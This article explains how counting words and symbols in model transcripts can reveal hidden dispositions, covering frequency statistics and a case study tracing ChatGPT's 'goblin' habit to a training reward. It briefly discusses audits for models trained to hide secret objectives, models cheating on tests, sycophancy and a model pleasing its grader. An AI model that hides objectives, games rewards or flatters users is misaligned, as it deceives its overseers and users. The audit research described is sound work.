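# Word and Symbol Counts as Cheap Signals of Hidden Dispositions in Language Models

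## Word counts, hidden dispositions and model audits

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of the word "goblin" by the company's models to a training reward that OpenAI had set without foreseeing this effect. Developers can read what a language model writes far more easily than they can find out why it writes it. What can an auditor learn about a model's tendencies by counting its words?

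The auditor starts from a lexical outlier, which is a word, phrase, emoji or script that a model uses much more or much less often than expected from a stated reference. The aim is to learn about a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, such as flattering users or cheating on tests. An outlier may be only a verbal tic, a word or phrase that a model repeats out of habit, and its frequency alone doesn't show whether it is a harmless tic or a side effect of a broader disposition.

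### Text, transcripts and training

Language models read and write text as tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or some bytes of a symbol, and a separate program called the tokenizer splits text into them. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the example of "trumpet", a common word that takes one token, and "flugelhorn", a rarer one that splits into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the length of an English token as roughly four characters, and notes that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can be different tokens. It is therefore safer to search for words in the finished text than in its tokens. Tokenizers also differ between model families, so comparing rates per million tokens can be misleading when two models split the same text differently.

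Words and symbols are counted in transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one interaction with a model: the instructions, the user's messages, the model's replies, the commands it sent to other software and what that software returned. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "chains of thought". The transcript includes this reasoning when it is available, but outsiders often can't see it because companies tend to show users only the answer.

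A developer first trains a model on a large body of text and then adjusts it. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, and a word that is common in the examples tends to become common in the output. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them using human preferences or an automatic check of correctness, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the high-scoring answers happen to share a word, training can make that word more common along with the quality the developer wanted.

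### Audits and the two senses of "hidden"

An audit is a planned search for unintended or hidden behaviour in a model. Sometimes "hidden" means only that the developers do not know about the behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard evaluations test the capabilities and dispositions their designers had in mind, so a shift that nobody thought of goes unmeasured. The goblins were hidden in this sense, even though they appeared in output that users could read.

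In other cases the model conceals the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained a model to have a secret objective and hide it, and other teams tried to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 similar test models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, so that researchers can score an auditor's guesses against a known answer. The models rarely disclose these behaviours when questioned. But some, including flattery and self-promotion, still appeared in ordinary replies, where an auditor can count them. A secret loyalty to one country is harder to count, since it may appear only when the conversation turns to a relevant subject.

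The main alternative to counting is an LLM classifier, a language model instructed to judge whether a transcript shows a described behaviour. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) turned to these classifiers because it had tested too many models on too many benchmarks for people to read every transcript. Other methods examine the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a network that breaks this activity into many features, which researchers can often interpret. Using one requires the ability to record the activity while the model runs.

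Counting requires no second model and no access to internals, and it takes so little computing power that a company can search all its traffic instead of a sample. *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Vals AI, searched the reasoning and messages of 102 models for swear words across 200,353 runs (attempts at a single task). The newer models alone had written 14.6 billion characters. At roughly four characters per token, a classifier would have had to process about 3.6 billion tokens to cover the same text.

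A fixed search rule also returns the same number whoever runs it. Classifiers are less consistent, and *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI and other bodies, advises validating a classifier again whenever the model behind it changes. The guide also reports that classifiers sometimes continued the task in the transcript instead of grading the transcript. The drawback of a string search is that it ignores meaning.

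### From a high count to a disposition

Inferring a disposition from a word count requires five claims to be true: the count is high, the excess is real, it comes from the model rather than the prompts or surrounding software, something in training caused it, and that cause also affects behaviour that matters. Any of these claims can be false even if the earlier ones are true. The swearing study is a good worked example because Vals AI published its counting rules along with its results.

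Even the count can be wrong. Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, wrote "fuck" 316 times in 2,655 runs. The firm had to exclude the programming languages Brainfuck and Boolfuck, a gene named FucK, and the output of other software, which the model had not written. The exclusions also caused undercounting. In one run, the model wrote a censored spelling of the word 787 times and the full spelling five times, but only the five full spellings were counted.

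The next step is to check whether the excess is real. Of the 316 uses, 241 came from two runs, and in one of those the model repeated the same few sentences in a loop until it reached the length limit. The other 75 uses were spread over 48 runs and are much better evidence about the model. The spread of a word's uses across transcripts is called its dispersion. Counting the runs that contain a word, instead of its total uses, keeps a loop from inflating the count.

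To call a count "high", an auditor also needs a reference corpus to compare it with, which may be human writing, an earlier model's output, or another model's output from the same prompts. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that raw frequency is not enough, since technical terms need repeating and reassurance suits some conversations. They recommend a comparison with text that has a similar purpose and audience. Human usage also changes. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 737,083 hours of podcast conversation and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly in unscripted speech. They attribute the rise to ChatGPT's release. An auditor who compares a model with recent human speech will therefore find a smaller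 excess of these words than one who uses older recordings. A count of zero can also mislead if the sample is too small. None of the 44 models in the Vals AI study that were released before 16 July 2026 swore, but 23 of them had supplied too little reasoning for the absence to mean much.

A real excess can still come from something other than the model. Nearly all of Inkling 2 Small's swearing came in long runs (48 of the 50 were at least 200 steps), and the benchmarks with the longest runs also had the most swearing, so Vals AI could not separate the effect of length from the effect of the task. The model behind a name can also change. Wu and colleagues record that on 25 September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a version modified to reduce repetition and kept the name, so a count that includes output from before and after that date mixes two models.

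An auditor cannot trace the excess to training from output alone, because many different training histories could have produced the same text. For example, Fireworks made Ember-1 by training Moonshot's Kimi K3 to reach the same results with about 40% fewer reasoning tokens, and Ember-1 swore in 1.8% of its runs while K3 swore in 0.5%. The extra training is the most obvious explanation, but Vals AI had 1,676 runs of one model and 3,771 of the other, and a different mix of tasks might explain part of the gap. According to TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026), Connor Frank, who wrote the study, does not fully understand why newer models in general swear more. His working theory is that laboratories now train models on harder tasks, and that models at dead ends produce the frustrated language found in the human text they learned from. Testing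 this would require access to the training itself, which outsiders seldom have.

The last link matters most to an auditor, but counts alone rarely establish it. Researchers writing on OpenAI's alignment blog give an example from programming. Suppose they train a model to believe that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop, and the model starts to write more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, which would be a worrying disposition. But it may equally have inferred that users want list comprehensions, or the training may just have made them more salient. The count would rise in all three cases. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers made the grader's supposed preference conflict with the user's or the developer's, so the model could not satisfy both.

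Wu and colleagues make a related point about sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or praising users without good reason. Phrase counts measure surface language, but detecting sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. A model can be sycophantic in a single sentence, or repeat a stock phrase while rejecting a false claim.

### Detecting a change and flagging a transcript

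How accurate a count has to be depends on its use. If an auditor wants to know whether a model as a whole has changed, the search can miss half the swearing and pick up a few false matches, provided it errs at about the same rate for the old and new versions. For example, on Terminal-Bench 4, one of the benchmarks in the swearing study, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of 198 runs and its predecessor, V2.5 Pro, in none of 198. The gap was wider on another benchmark, Code Migration, where the older model never swore in 140 runs and the newer one did so in 42 of its 260.

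An auditor may instead want to pick out single transcripts for someone to read. In that case, each miss leaves a relevant transcript unread, and each false match wastes a reader's time. Swearing, for example, would miss most failed runs if used as a flag. Inkling 2 Small failed 46 of the 48 graded runs in which it swore, compared with about 75% of all its graded runs, but 96% of its failed runs contained no swearing. TechSpot reports that, across all the models, 12% of runs with swearing succeeded, compared with 39% of runs overall. That comparison pools models and tasks of very different difficulty, and a hard task can cause both the swearing and the failure.

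Flagging is harder still when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 100 transcripts in a million show something dangerous, and that a certain word appears in half of those and in 1% of the rest. A search for the word returns about 10,050 transcripts, of which only 50, or about one in 200, are dangerous. The total is also a poor measure of how common the behaviour is. If the number of dangerous transcripts doubled, the search would return about 50 more, which is well within the ordinary variation between samples of a million transcripts.

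The reverse inference, from a population of texts to a single text, also fails. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Researchers derived this figure from an excess of certain words across millions of abstracts, so it cannot show how any particular abstract was written.

Dubois and colleagues found keyword flagging inadequate while investigating why models did unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Some transcripts showed models declining to carry out key steps, so the team searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to see how common this was. The search found a few cases, but further reading turned up clear refusals that contained none of the expected words. The phrasing varied most between generations of models, so the team built an LLM classifier with four grades of refusal.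 This variation also makes word counts unreliable for comparing model versions, because the count can fall when a new version refuses as often as the old one but in different words.

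## How to tell a real frequency outlier from chance

A word's count can rise because a model's behavior has changed, or because the sample happened to include a few unusual transcripts. To tell which happened, an auditor measures the excess and estimates how large an excess chance alone could produce. Linguists have compared word frequencies between collections of text for decades, and their methods and mistakes are relevant to language models.

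### Ratios and rare words

The simplest measure is the over-representation ratio, a word's frequency in the model's text divided by its frequency in the reference corpus. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, use it to find phrases that models overuse in fiction:

ρ(p) = f_LLM(p) / f_human(p)

Here p is a word or phrase, f_LLM(p) is its frequency in the model's text, and f_human(p) is its frequency in human text. A ratio of 3 means the model uses p three times as often as people do.

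The ratio is unreliable for words that are rare in the reference, because the denominator is then tiny and rests on little evidence. Suppose a name appears five times in a million words of model output and once in ten million words of human text. The ratio is 50. If the human text had contained the name twice, the ratio would be 25, and if it had not contained the name at all, the ratio would be infinite. Rarity in human writing also partly explains why Paech and colleagues report a ratio above 85,000 for one character's name.

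*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) describes the same problem in US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which fits the debate. But the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4, though the word has no obvious connection to either party's position. Subtracting one party's rate from the other's has the opposite problem. It ranks "to" and "the" near the top, because small chance differences in very common words outweigh differences in rarer ones.

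Two common fixes don't help much. Setting a minimum count removes the rarest words, but words that barely pass the minimum then fill the top of the list. Deleting function words such as "the" and "of" also deletes "her", which was an important word in a debate about abortion.

### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe and colleagues recommend dividing the difference between two texts by its uncertainty, after pulling both texts towards an ordinary rate of use. For a single word, the difference is

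δ = log[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

The word appears y₁ times in the first text, such as a new model's output, which has n₁ words in total. The same counts for the reference are y₂ and n₂. The formula adds α imaginary uses of the word to each text, and α₀ is the sum of these imaginary uses over the whole vocabulary. Without them, each square bracket would contain the word's odds, meaning its uses divided by the number of all other words in the text. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, doubling the odds moves δ as far above zero as halving them moves it below.

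The imaginary uses are called a Dirichlet prior, after a standard probability distribution for shares that add up to one. The prior is informative when it reflects how common each word normally is:

α = α₀ × (the word's share of a large background corpus)

If α₀ is 500,000, a word that makes up 5% of the background corpus gets 25,000 imaginary uses, and a word that appears twice per million gets one. A larger α₀ pulls every difference closer to zero, so the auditor needs more evidence before calling a word unusual.

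The variance of δ, which measures how much it would vary between samples, is approximately

σ² ≈ 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α)

and the final score is

z = δ / σ

where σ, the square root of the variance, is the standard deviation. If the two texts really used a word at the same rate, z would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in 20.

In an invented example, two samples have a million words each and α₀ is 500,000. A rare word with an α of 1 appears four times in the new sample and never in the old one. Its ratio is infinite, but δ is log(5/1), or about 1.6, and σ is about 1.1, so z is only 1.5. A common word with an α of 500 appears 1,200 times in the new sample and 1,000 times in the old one. Its ratio is only 1.2, but z is about 3.5. The evidence for a change is much stronger for the common word, although the change is small. An auditor should therefore report the ratio or δ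 next to z.

In the Senate speeches, the informative prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the 20 most Republican words. The replacements included forms of "alive", "infant" and "brutal".

Many programs for text analysis use an older method, the log-likelihood ratio test. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, proposed it because tests that assume a bell curve go badly wrong for rare words. For a word that should turn up 0.01 times in a sample of 100 words, such a test exaggerates the significance of a single appearance by a factor of about 4 × 10²⁰. Dunning's test compares how well two separate rates explain the counts with how well one shared rate explains them:

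G² = 2 × [log L(p₁, k₁, n₁) + log L(p₂, k₂, n₂) − log L(p, k₁, n₁) − log L(p, k₂, n₂)]

L(p, k, n) = pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a text uses the word k times among n words, its rate is k/n. The rates in the two texts are p₁ and p₂, and p is the rate in both texts combined. A large G² means that one shared rate fits the texts poorly. The test puts rare and common words on the same scale, but it uses no prior, and G² alone doesn't show which text has the higher rate.

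### Words cluster within transcripts

Both the z-score and Dunning's test treat every word of a text as an independent draw, but real writing repeats words far more than that assumption predicts. Church measured this in Associated Press stories in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*. The probability that a story mentioned the name "Noriega" was about 0.006. If mentions were independent, the probability of two in the same story would be about 0.006², or 0.000036. The actual probability was about 0.0045, more than a hundred times higher, because a story that mentions Noriega once usually does so again.

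Words with distinctive content cluster the most. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in the news stories, but when "Kennedy" appeared in the first half of a story, it had a 27% to 40% chance of appearing again in the second half, compared with about 5% for "except". Auditors tend to look for distinctive words, so clustering is an especially serious problem for them.

The effective sample size is much closer to the number of transcripts than to the number of words or tokens. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from British fiction. Male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times. Dunning's test gives a p-value below 0.0001, where the p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if male and female authors in general used the name equally often. But all 408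 uses by men came from one text, and only five of the 409 texts contained the name. A test that resamples whole texts gives a p-value of 0.78.

Lijffijt and colleagues then checked how often this matters. They randomly divided the fiction into two groups of 200 texts, tested 3,302 words for a difference between the groups, and repeated this 500 times. Any difference was therefore due to chance, so a sound test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Dunning's test failed for 65% of the words, including very common ones. The best text-level tests failed for 3.6%, nearly all of them infrequent words concentrated in a few texts. When they shuffled individual words instead of whole texts, Dunning's test gave p-values that were too low for only 3.9% of words, so clustering had caused most of its errors.

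Bestgen (2017), in *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests*, checked whether the flagged differences hold up in new data. He compared a million words of British English with a million of American English, then looked for the same differences in two much larger collections. Dunning's test flagged 805 words at a significance threshold of one in a million, and 81% of them differed in the same direction in the larger collections. A word with no real difference would pass that check about half the time, so the share of false positives may be closer to 40% than to the 19% that failed. Two text-level tests flagged 122 and 104 words, and about 99% of each list passed. Even after a generous allowance for words that passed by chance, about 500 of the words from Dunning's test probably reflected real differences, and the text-level tests missed most of them.

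The easiest remedy is to count transcripts that contain the word, as with the swearing runs. The auditor can keep the same formulas, with y as the number of these transcripts and n as the total. This method also suits emojis, such as the cyclone in conversations between copies of Anthropic's model Claude, because a model can print a symbol many times in one message. However, it misses a change from one use per transcript to five. Longer transcripts are also more likely to contain any given word, so a new model that simply writes more will appear to have picked up many new habits.

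Resampling whole transcripts keeps repeated uses of a word in the same transcript together. In a bootstrap, a program draws transcripts at random from the sample, returning each one before the next draw, until it has a new sample of the original size. It then recalculates the word's frequency. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. If one transcript supplies most of the uses, the interval will be very wide.

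In a permutation test, an auditor repeatedly shuffles the transcripts between the two models and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, points out that this works with almost any score, so an auditor can attach a p-value even to a simple log ratio. Bestgen prefers permutation to the bootstrap test that Lijffijt's team used, partly because that test does not resample under the hypothesis of no difference. The drawback of permutation is computing time, because the smallest possible p-value is about one divided by the number of shuffles. Bestgen needed a million shuffles to reach the one-in-a-million threshold.

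Auditors can also describe dispersion with a single number. Gries (2008), in *Dispersions and adjusted frequencies in corpora*, proposed a measure called deviation of proportions:

DP = ½ × Σ |sᵢ − vᵢ|

The sum runs over all transcripts, where sᵢ is transcript i's share of all the text and vᵢ is its share of the word's uses. DP is 0 when the uses are spread exactly in proportion to length. If ten transcripts have equal length and one contains every use, DP is 0.9, which becomes 1 when divided by one minus the smallest share of the text. There is no formula for the uncertainty of such measures, and *Bootstrapping dispersion measures* (2025) recommends estimating it by resampling too.

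DP doesn't help much with very rare words in short transcripts. A word that appears once each in 55 of a million messages is spread about as evenly as it could be, but its DP is still almost 1 because nearly all the messages lack it. The number of separate transcripts or users is more informative here.

Transcripts may not be independent. One person can start dozens of conversations about the same novel, and a test may include 200 answers to each of 50 prompts. Such a test produces 10,000 transcripts but covers only 50 situations, so the auditor should resample the prompts, keeping all the answers to each prompt together. As a simpler safeguard, Paech and colleagues keep a phrase in a model's profile only if it occurs in answers to at least three prompts.

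### One word or fifty thousand

Suppose a word appears in 20 of a million messages before a company releases a new version of its model, and in 55 of a million afterwards. For rare events, the variance of a count is roughly the count itself, so the variance of the difference is about 20 + 55 = 75 and its standard deviation is about 8.7. The rise of 35 is therefore about 4 standard deviations.

If the auditor had named the word in advance, this would be strong evidence of a change, since a rise of that size happens by chance only about once in 37,000 tries. But if the auditor found the word by scanning 50,000 words, chance alone would produce about one such rise. This estimate is rough because many of the words will be too rare to rise that much, while clustering makes large rises more common.

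The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on the sample size. With 100,000 messages, the same rates would give counts of about 2 before the release and 5.5 after it. That difference is only 1.3 standard deviations, and chance would produce a rise of that size about one time in ten. An outside auditor with a small sample may therefore be unable to detect a change that the company can see clearly.

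Clustering within conversations also weakens the result. If each conversation that contains the word has it in five messages, the 20 and 55 messages come from only 4 and 11 conversations. The rise is then about 1.8 standard deviations, which isn't convincing even for a word chosen in advance.

The strictest way to correct for testing many words is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false positive by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false positive at 5% across 50,000 words, each word needs a p-value of one in a million, which corresponds to a rise of about 4.75 standard deviations. The word in the example falls short. It would have had to appear in about 64 messages after the release to pass.

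This rule rejects many real changes, and an auditor who plans to investigate each candidate anyway may accept a few false ones. False-discovery control limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged words. In the usual procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k at which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

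where p₍ₖ₎ is the p-value at rank k, m is the number of words tested and q is the share of false positives the auditor will tolerate. Every word up to that rank goes on the list. With q at 5%, the word in the example would qualify if at least 27 of the 50,000 words had p-values as small as its own. Chance would supply about 1.3 of those 27, or 5%. If it were the only word that had jumped so far, the auditor would have no good reason to think it was more than the one expected by chance.

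The number of tests has to include everything the auditor looked at. Someone who scans words, word pairs and emoji in ten languages after each of six releases has run far more than 50,000 tests, even if they report only one word. The best solution is often to take a single word found by the scan and test it on fresh samples from both versions of the model, where it counts as named in advance. The old version needs a fresh sample too, because a scan tends to select words whose earlier count was low by luck. For the same reason, the first estimate of the rise is usually too large.

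A company with billions of messages has the opposite problem. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, argues that with enough text, researchers can almost always reject the hypothesis of no difference. He split 820 British texts at random into two collections and still found that very common words differed far more than a word-by-word test predicts. Lijffijt's results suggest that whole-text tests would fix this problem, since random halves don't differ systematically. But two versions of a model probably differ slightly in how often they use nearly every word, and with enough data even a sound test will detect this. The auditor therefore needs a minimum size of change as well as a p-value threshold, and should set both before looking at the results.

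### Choosing the reference

Human text is the natural reference for finding words that a model overuses compared with people, but genre differences can distort the comparison. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of 500 American documents, Church found that "said" appeared more than 15 times in many press and fiction documents but hardly at all in scholarly ones. A model that writes technical answers would therefore seem to underuse "said" if the reference were newspapers.

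*Antislop* has a milder mismatch. It compares model output from fiction prompts with human rates that, for single words, come from a general word-frequency list. Part of the excess of a word such as "whispered" may therefore come from the genre rather than the model. For phrases, Paech and colleagues used stories from Reddit and out-of-copyright books, which are closer in genre, though many of the books are old.

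The previous version of the same model is a better reference for an auditor who wants to know what a release changed, because much of the house style is the same in both versions and cancels out. But a word that both versions overuse equally will not show up, so the comparison can miss a habit that began several releases ago.

In live use, a word's rate can also differ between versions because the users and their requests have changed. Suppose the word in the earlier example appears in 706 of every million storytelling messages and in 6 of every million others. If storytelling grows from 2% to 7% of messages, the overall rate rises from 20 to 55 per million, although the model writes exactly as before. A larger sample only measures this misleading rise more precisely. Such shifts can be large in news text, where Church estimated the chance of finding "hostages" in the second half of an Associated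 Press story at 1.3% in 1991 and 0.44% in 1993.

The auditor can guard against this by comparing rates within each topic, or by reweighting the new messages to match the old mix of topics. In the storytelling example, reweighting brings the rate back to 20. Monroe and colleagues sorted the Senate speeches by topic before comparing the parties. But these methods correct only for differences the auditor has recorded. In the study of British fiction, female authors used "her" about two and a half times as often as male authors, a difference that easily passed the text-level test. Lijffijt and colleagues caution that about half of the women's text was written for female readers, while most of the men's was for a mixed readership, so the audience may explain part of the gap.

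A developer can avoid most of these problems by running both versions in the same week and assigning users to them at random. The two groups of users, and their first requests, then differ only by chance. Later messages can still diverge because users respond to what the model writes and may pick up its vocabulary. The auditor should therefore count only the model's own words and check separately for cases where the user used the word first.

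Outsiders can rarely assign users to one version or the other, but they can give both versions the same prompts, with the same instructions and settings, and collect several answers to each. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt removes differences in topic. The result still applies only to the prompts chosen. If the word appears mainly in long storytelling sessions, an auditor who asks only short factual questions will miss the change, no matter how many answers they collect.

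## The goblin case: a word count traced to a reward signal

Unlike outside auditors, OpenAI can count words across all of ChatGPT's traffic, split the counts by user setting, and inspect the rewards it used in training. It needed all three to explain ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". It published its explanation on 29 April 2026, about five months after its first count.

### Two rounds of counting

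In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked that the check include those words. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase had not shown up in OpenAI's usual evaluations and training metrics.

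OpenAI did not find the rise especially alarming at the time. ChatGPT has so much traffic that chance is very unlikely to explain the rise, but it could still have been trivial in absolute terms. A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many uses, and the company gives no starting rate. If the word had gone from 4 in every 100,000 responses to 11, few people would have noticed.

Users noticed after GPT-5.4 was released in March 2026. In the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a user called pants2 complained that the word appeared in almost every conversation. In one chat, the model had used it three times in four messages, with phrases such as "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI's staff had also seen the increase, and the company began a second analysis.

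This time it broke the count down by "personality", a ChatGPT setting that changes the model's tone through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The prompt for the Nerdy personality described a playful, wise mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average:

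Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34

The first rate is about 78 times the second. Both rates count mentions of the word rather than responses that contain it, so a few conversations that repeat it many times could inflate the ratio, though probably not enough to create a gap this wide.

A chart by OpenAI compares goblin mentions in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by personality setting. Mentions rose by 3,881% with Nerdy, 737% with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with Default, and fell with Efficient and Professional. A prompt that asks for playful language might be enough to produce goblins, but the same setting existed under the earlier model, so the prompt alone probably doesn't explain the increase.

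These figures allow a rough estimate of how concentrated the word had been before. A rise of 3,881% is a factor of about 40. If mentions in all the other responses together grew by about as much as in Default, a factor of 1.64, then the ratio under GPT-5.2 was

78 × 1.64 / 40 ≈ 3

This assumes that the chart and the traffic shares describe similar periods. Unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt between the two models, the prompt accounts for a factor of about three, and a change in the model accounts for most of the rest. If the estimate is right, a breakdown by personality might not have revealed much in November, when the word was probably less concentrated.

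### Comparing the rewards

OpenAI suspected that the creature words came from the part of training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither, which removed differences in topic. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

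That percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the scoring advantage. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets. A reward unaffected by goblin mentions would still favour them in about half of the datasets by chance. The smallest number of datasets that could yield 76.2% is 21, and such a reward would favour goblins in at least 16 of 21 about one time in 75. The same percentage across 100 datasets would effectively rule out chance. Even with only 21, the result is fairly convincing, because the Nerdy traffic had pointed to this reward before anyone compared the scores.

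The comparison can't show that the word itself raised the score. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the jokes around the word may have raised the score instead. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the same answer again would be a more direct test, but OpenAI reports no such test. Training would have made the word more common in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the reward favoured playfulness in general, a developer who deleted the creature words and kept the reward might soon see another odd word become common.

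### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet people using other personalities also saw goblins mentioned in answers. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions increased in samples with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. For example, if the rate rose from 10 to 50 per thousand answers with the prompt, a rate of 0.2 per thousand without it would have risen to almost 1. This is plausible because training adjusts a single set of parameters, which the model uses with every prompt.

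In ChatGPT itself, mentions grew about 40-fold with Nerdy but only 1.6-fold with Default, and OpenAI does not explain why this differs from the parallel rise during training. Its chart compares two released models instead of two stages of one training run, so other training may have suppressed the habit in the plainer personalities, and users may have changed what they asked for. The increases were largest for the playful personalities and absent from the businesslike ones, which suggests that the habit spread furthest where a goblin metaphor would fit.

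OpenAI describes a second route. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning or as preference data, in which a label marks the better of two answers. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round of training directly teaches the model to use the word. The model then writes it more often, so more of the next examples mention goblins. This loop can continue without the original reward.

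A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", which is what the loop would produce. However, OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without those examples, so it is unknown how much of the spread came from the reused answers and how much came directly from the reward.

GPT-5.5 provides the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with this model, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

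The investigation also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, so counting only "goblin" had underestimated the habit. "Frog" looked like another candidate, but OpenAI found that most of its uses were legitimate. Wu and colleagues call a word a tic only if there is little reason to use it in the conversation, as is usually the case for a goblin in an explanation of insurance exclusions. A string search can't distinguish such uses from relevant ones, such as a frog in an answer about amphibians.

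### The fixes

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Based on the traffic shares, we would expect retiring it to cut mentions by about two-thirds even if the model didn't change. The drop therefore confirms where most of the mentions came from, but it doesn't test whether the reward caused them.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees who tested that model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction was visible in files OpenAI had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

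Jeremy Laird of PC Gamer called the instruction a band-aid that left the root cause alone. That is a fair description of the fix for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI even published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the goblins back. It is less fair as a description of the changes in training, which do address the cause. Testing whether those changes worked requires a model trained entirely after them, and OpenAI's April account ends with GPT-5.5. TechRadar's *Sam Altman just dropped a big hint that GPT-6 is coming soon* quotes OpenAI's chief executive as promising the next model "with extra goblins", but he was joking, and the remark doesn't indicate how often the model will mention them.

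### What outsiders could work out

Each time, people noticed the habit before OpenAI measured it. Users and a safety researcher noticed it in November, users and staff in March, and employees while testing GPT-5.5. OpenAI's word counts then showed a trend. OpenAI found the source by breaking the counts down by personality, and explained it by comparing rewards. Outsiders could count the words but didn't have the user settings or the rewards, and their guesses about the cause varied widely.

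On 28 April, Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, reasoned from the Codex instruction that the model would probably mention goblins a lot without it, since companies usually keep system prompts as short as possible. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces his remark. Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models, then plotted creature words across successive GPT models in its own traffic and confirmed the trend. Arena added no instruction against goblins, so its data showed how GPT-5.5 behaved without one.

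*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes a failed attempt to reproduce the habit with short prompts. A tester asked five GPT models several questions, ten times each. When asked to name a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and only GPT-5.2 ever answered "goblin" without a system prompt. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced goblins in 2 of 50 answers without a system prompt. The tester took these results as evidence against an accident of training, and leaned towards explaining the habit as a weak tendency that coding personas sometimes bring out.

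OpenAI's account contradicted this soon afterwards. The goblins appeared in metaphors, which don't fit in a one-word answer. Ten attempts are also too few to reliably detect a rare word. If one answer in 100 contained it, about 90% of ten-answer sets would not include it at all.

The same post collects guesses from before OpenAI's explanation. The blogger Scott Alexander came closest. He suggested that models trying too hard to write well become fixated on one or two tricks, that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery, and that training had amplified this preference. He was right that feedback had amplified a stylistic trick, but OpenAI traced the feedback to the reward for a personality and doesn't mention raters who liked goblins. Andy Ayrey proposed that heavy training on code caused the habit, because engineers call strange bugs "cursed" and this way of thinking might have grown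 into a wider tic. That would fit the goblins in Codex, but it doesn't explain why they were so concentrated in one ChatGPT personality.

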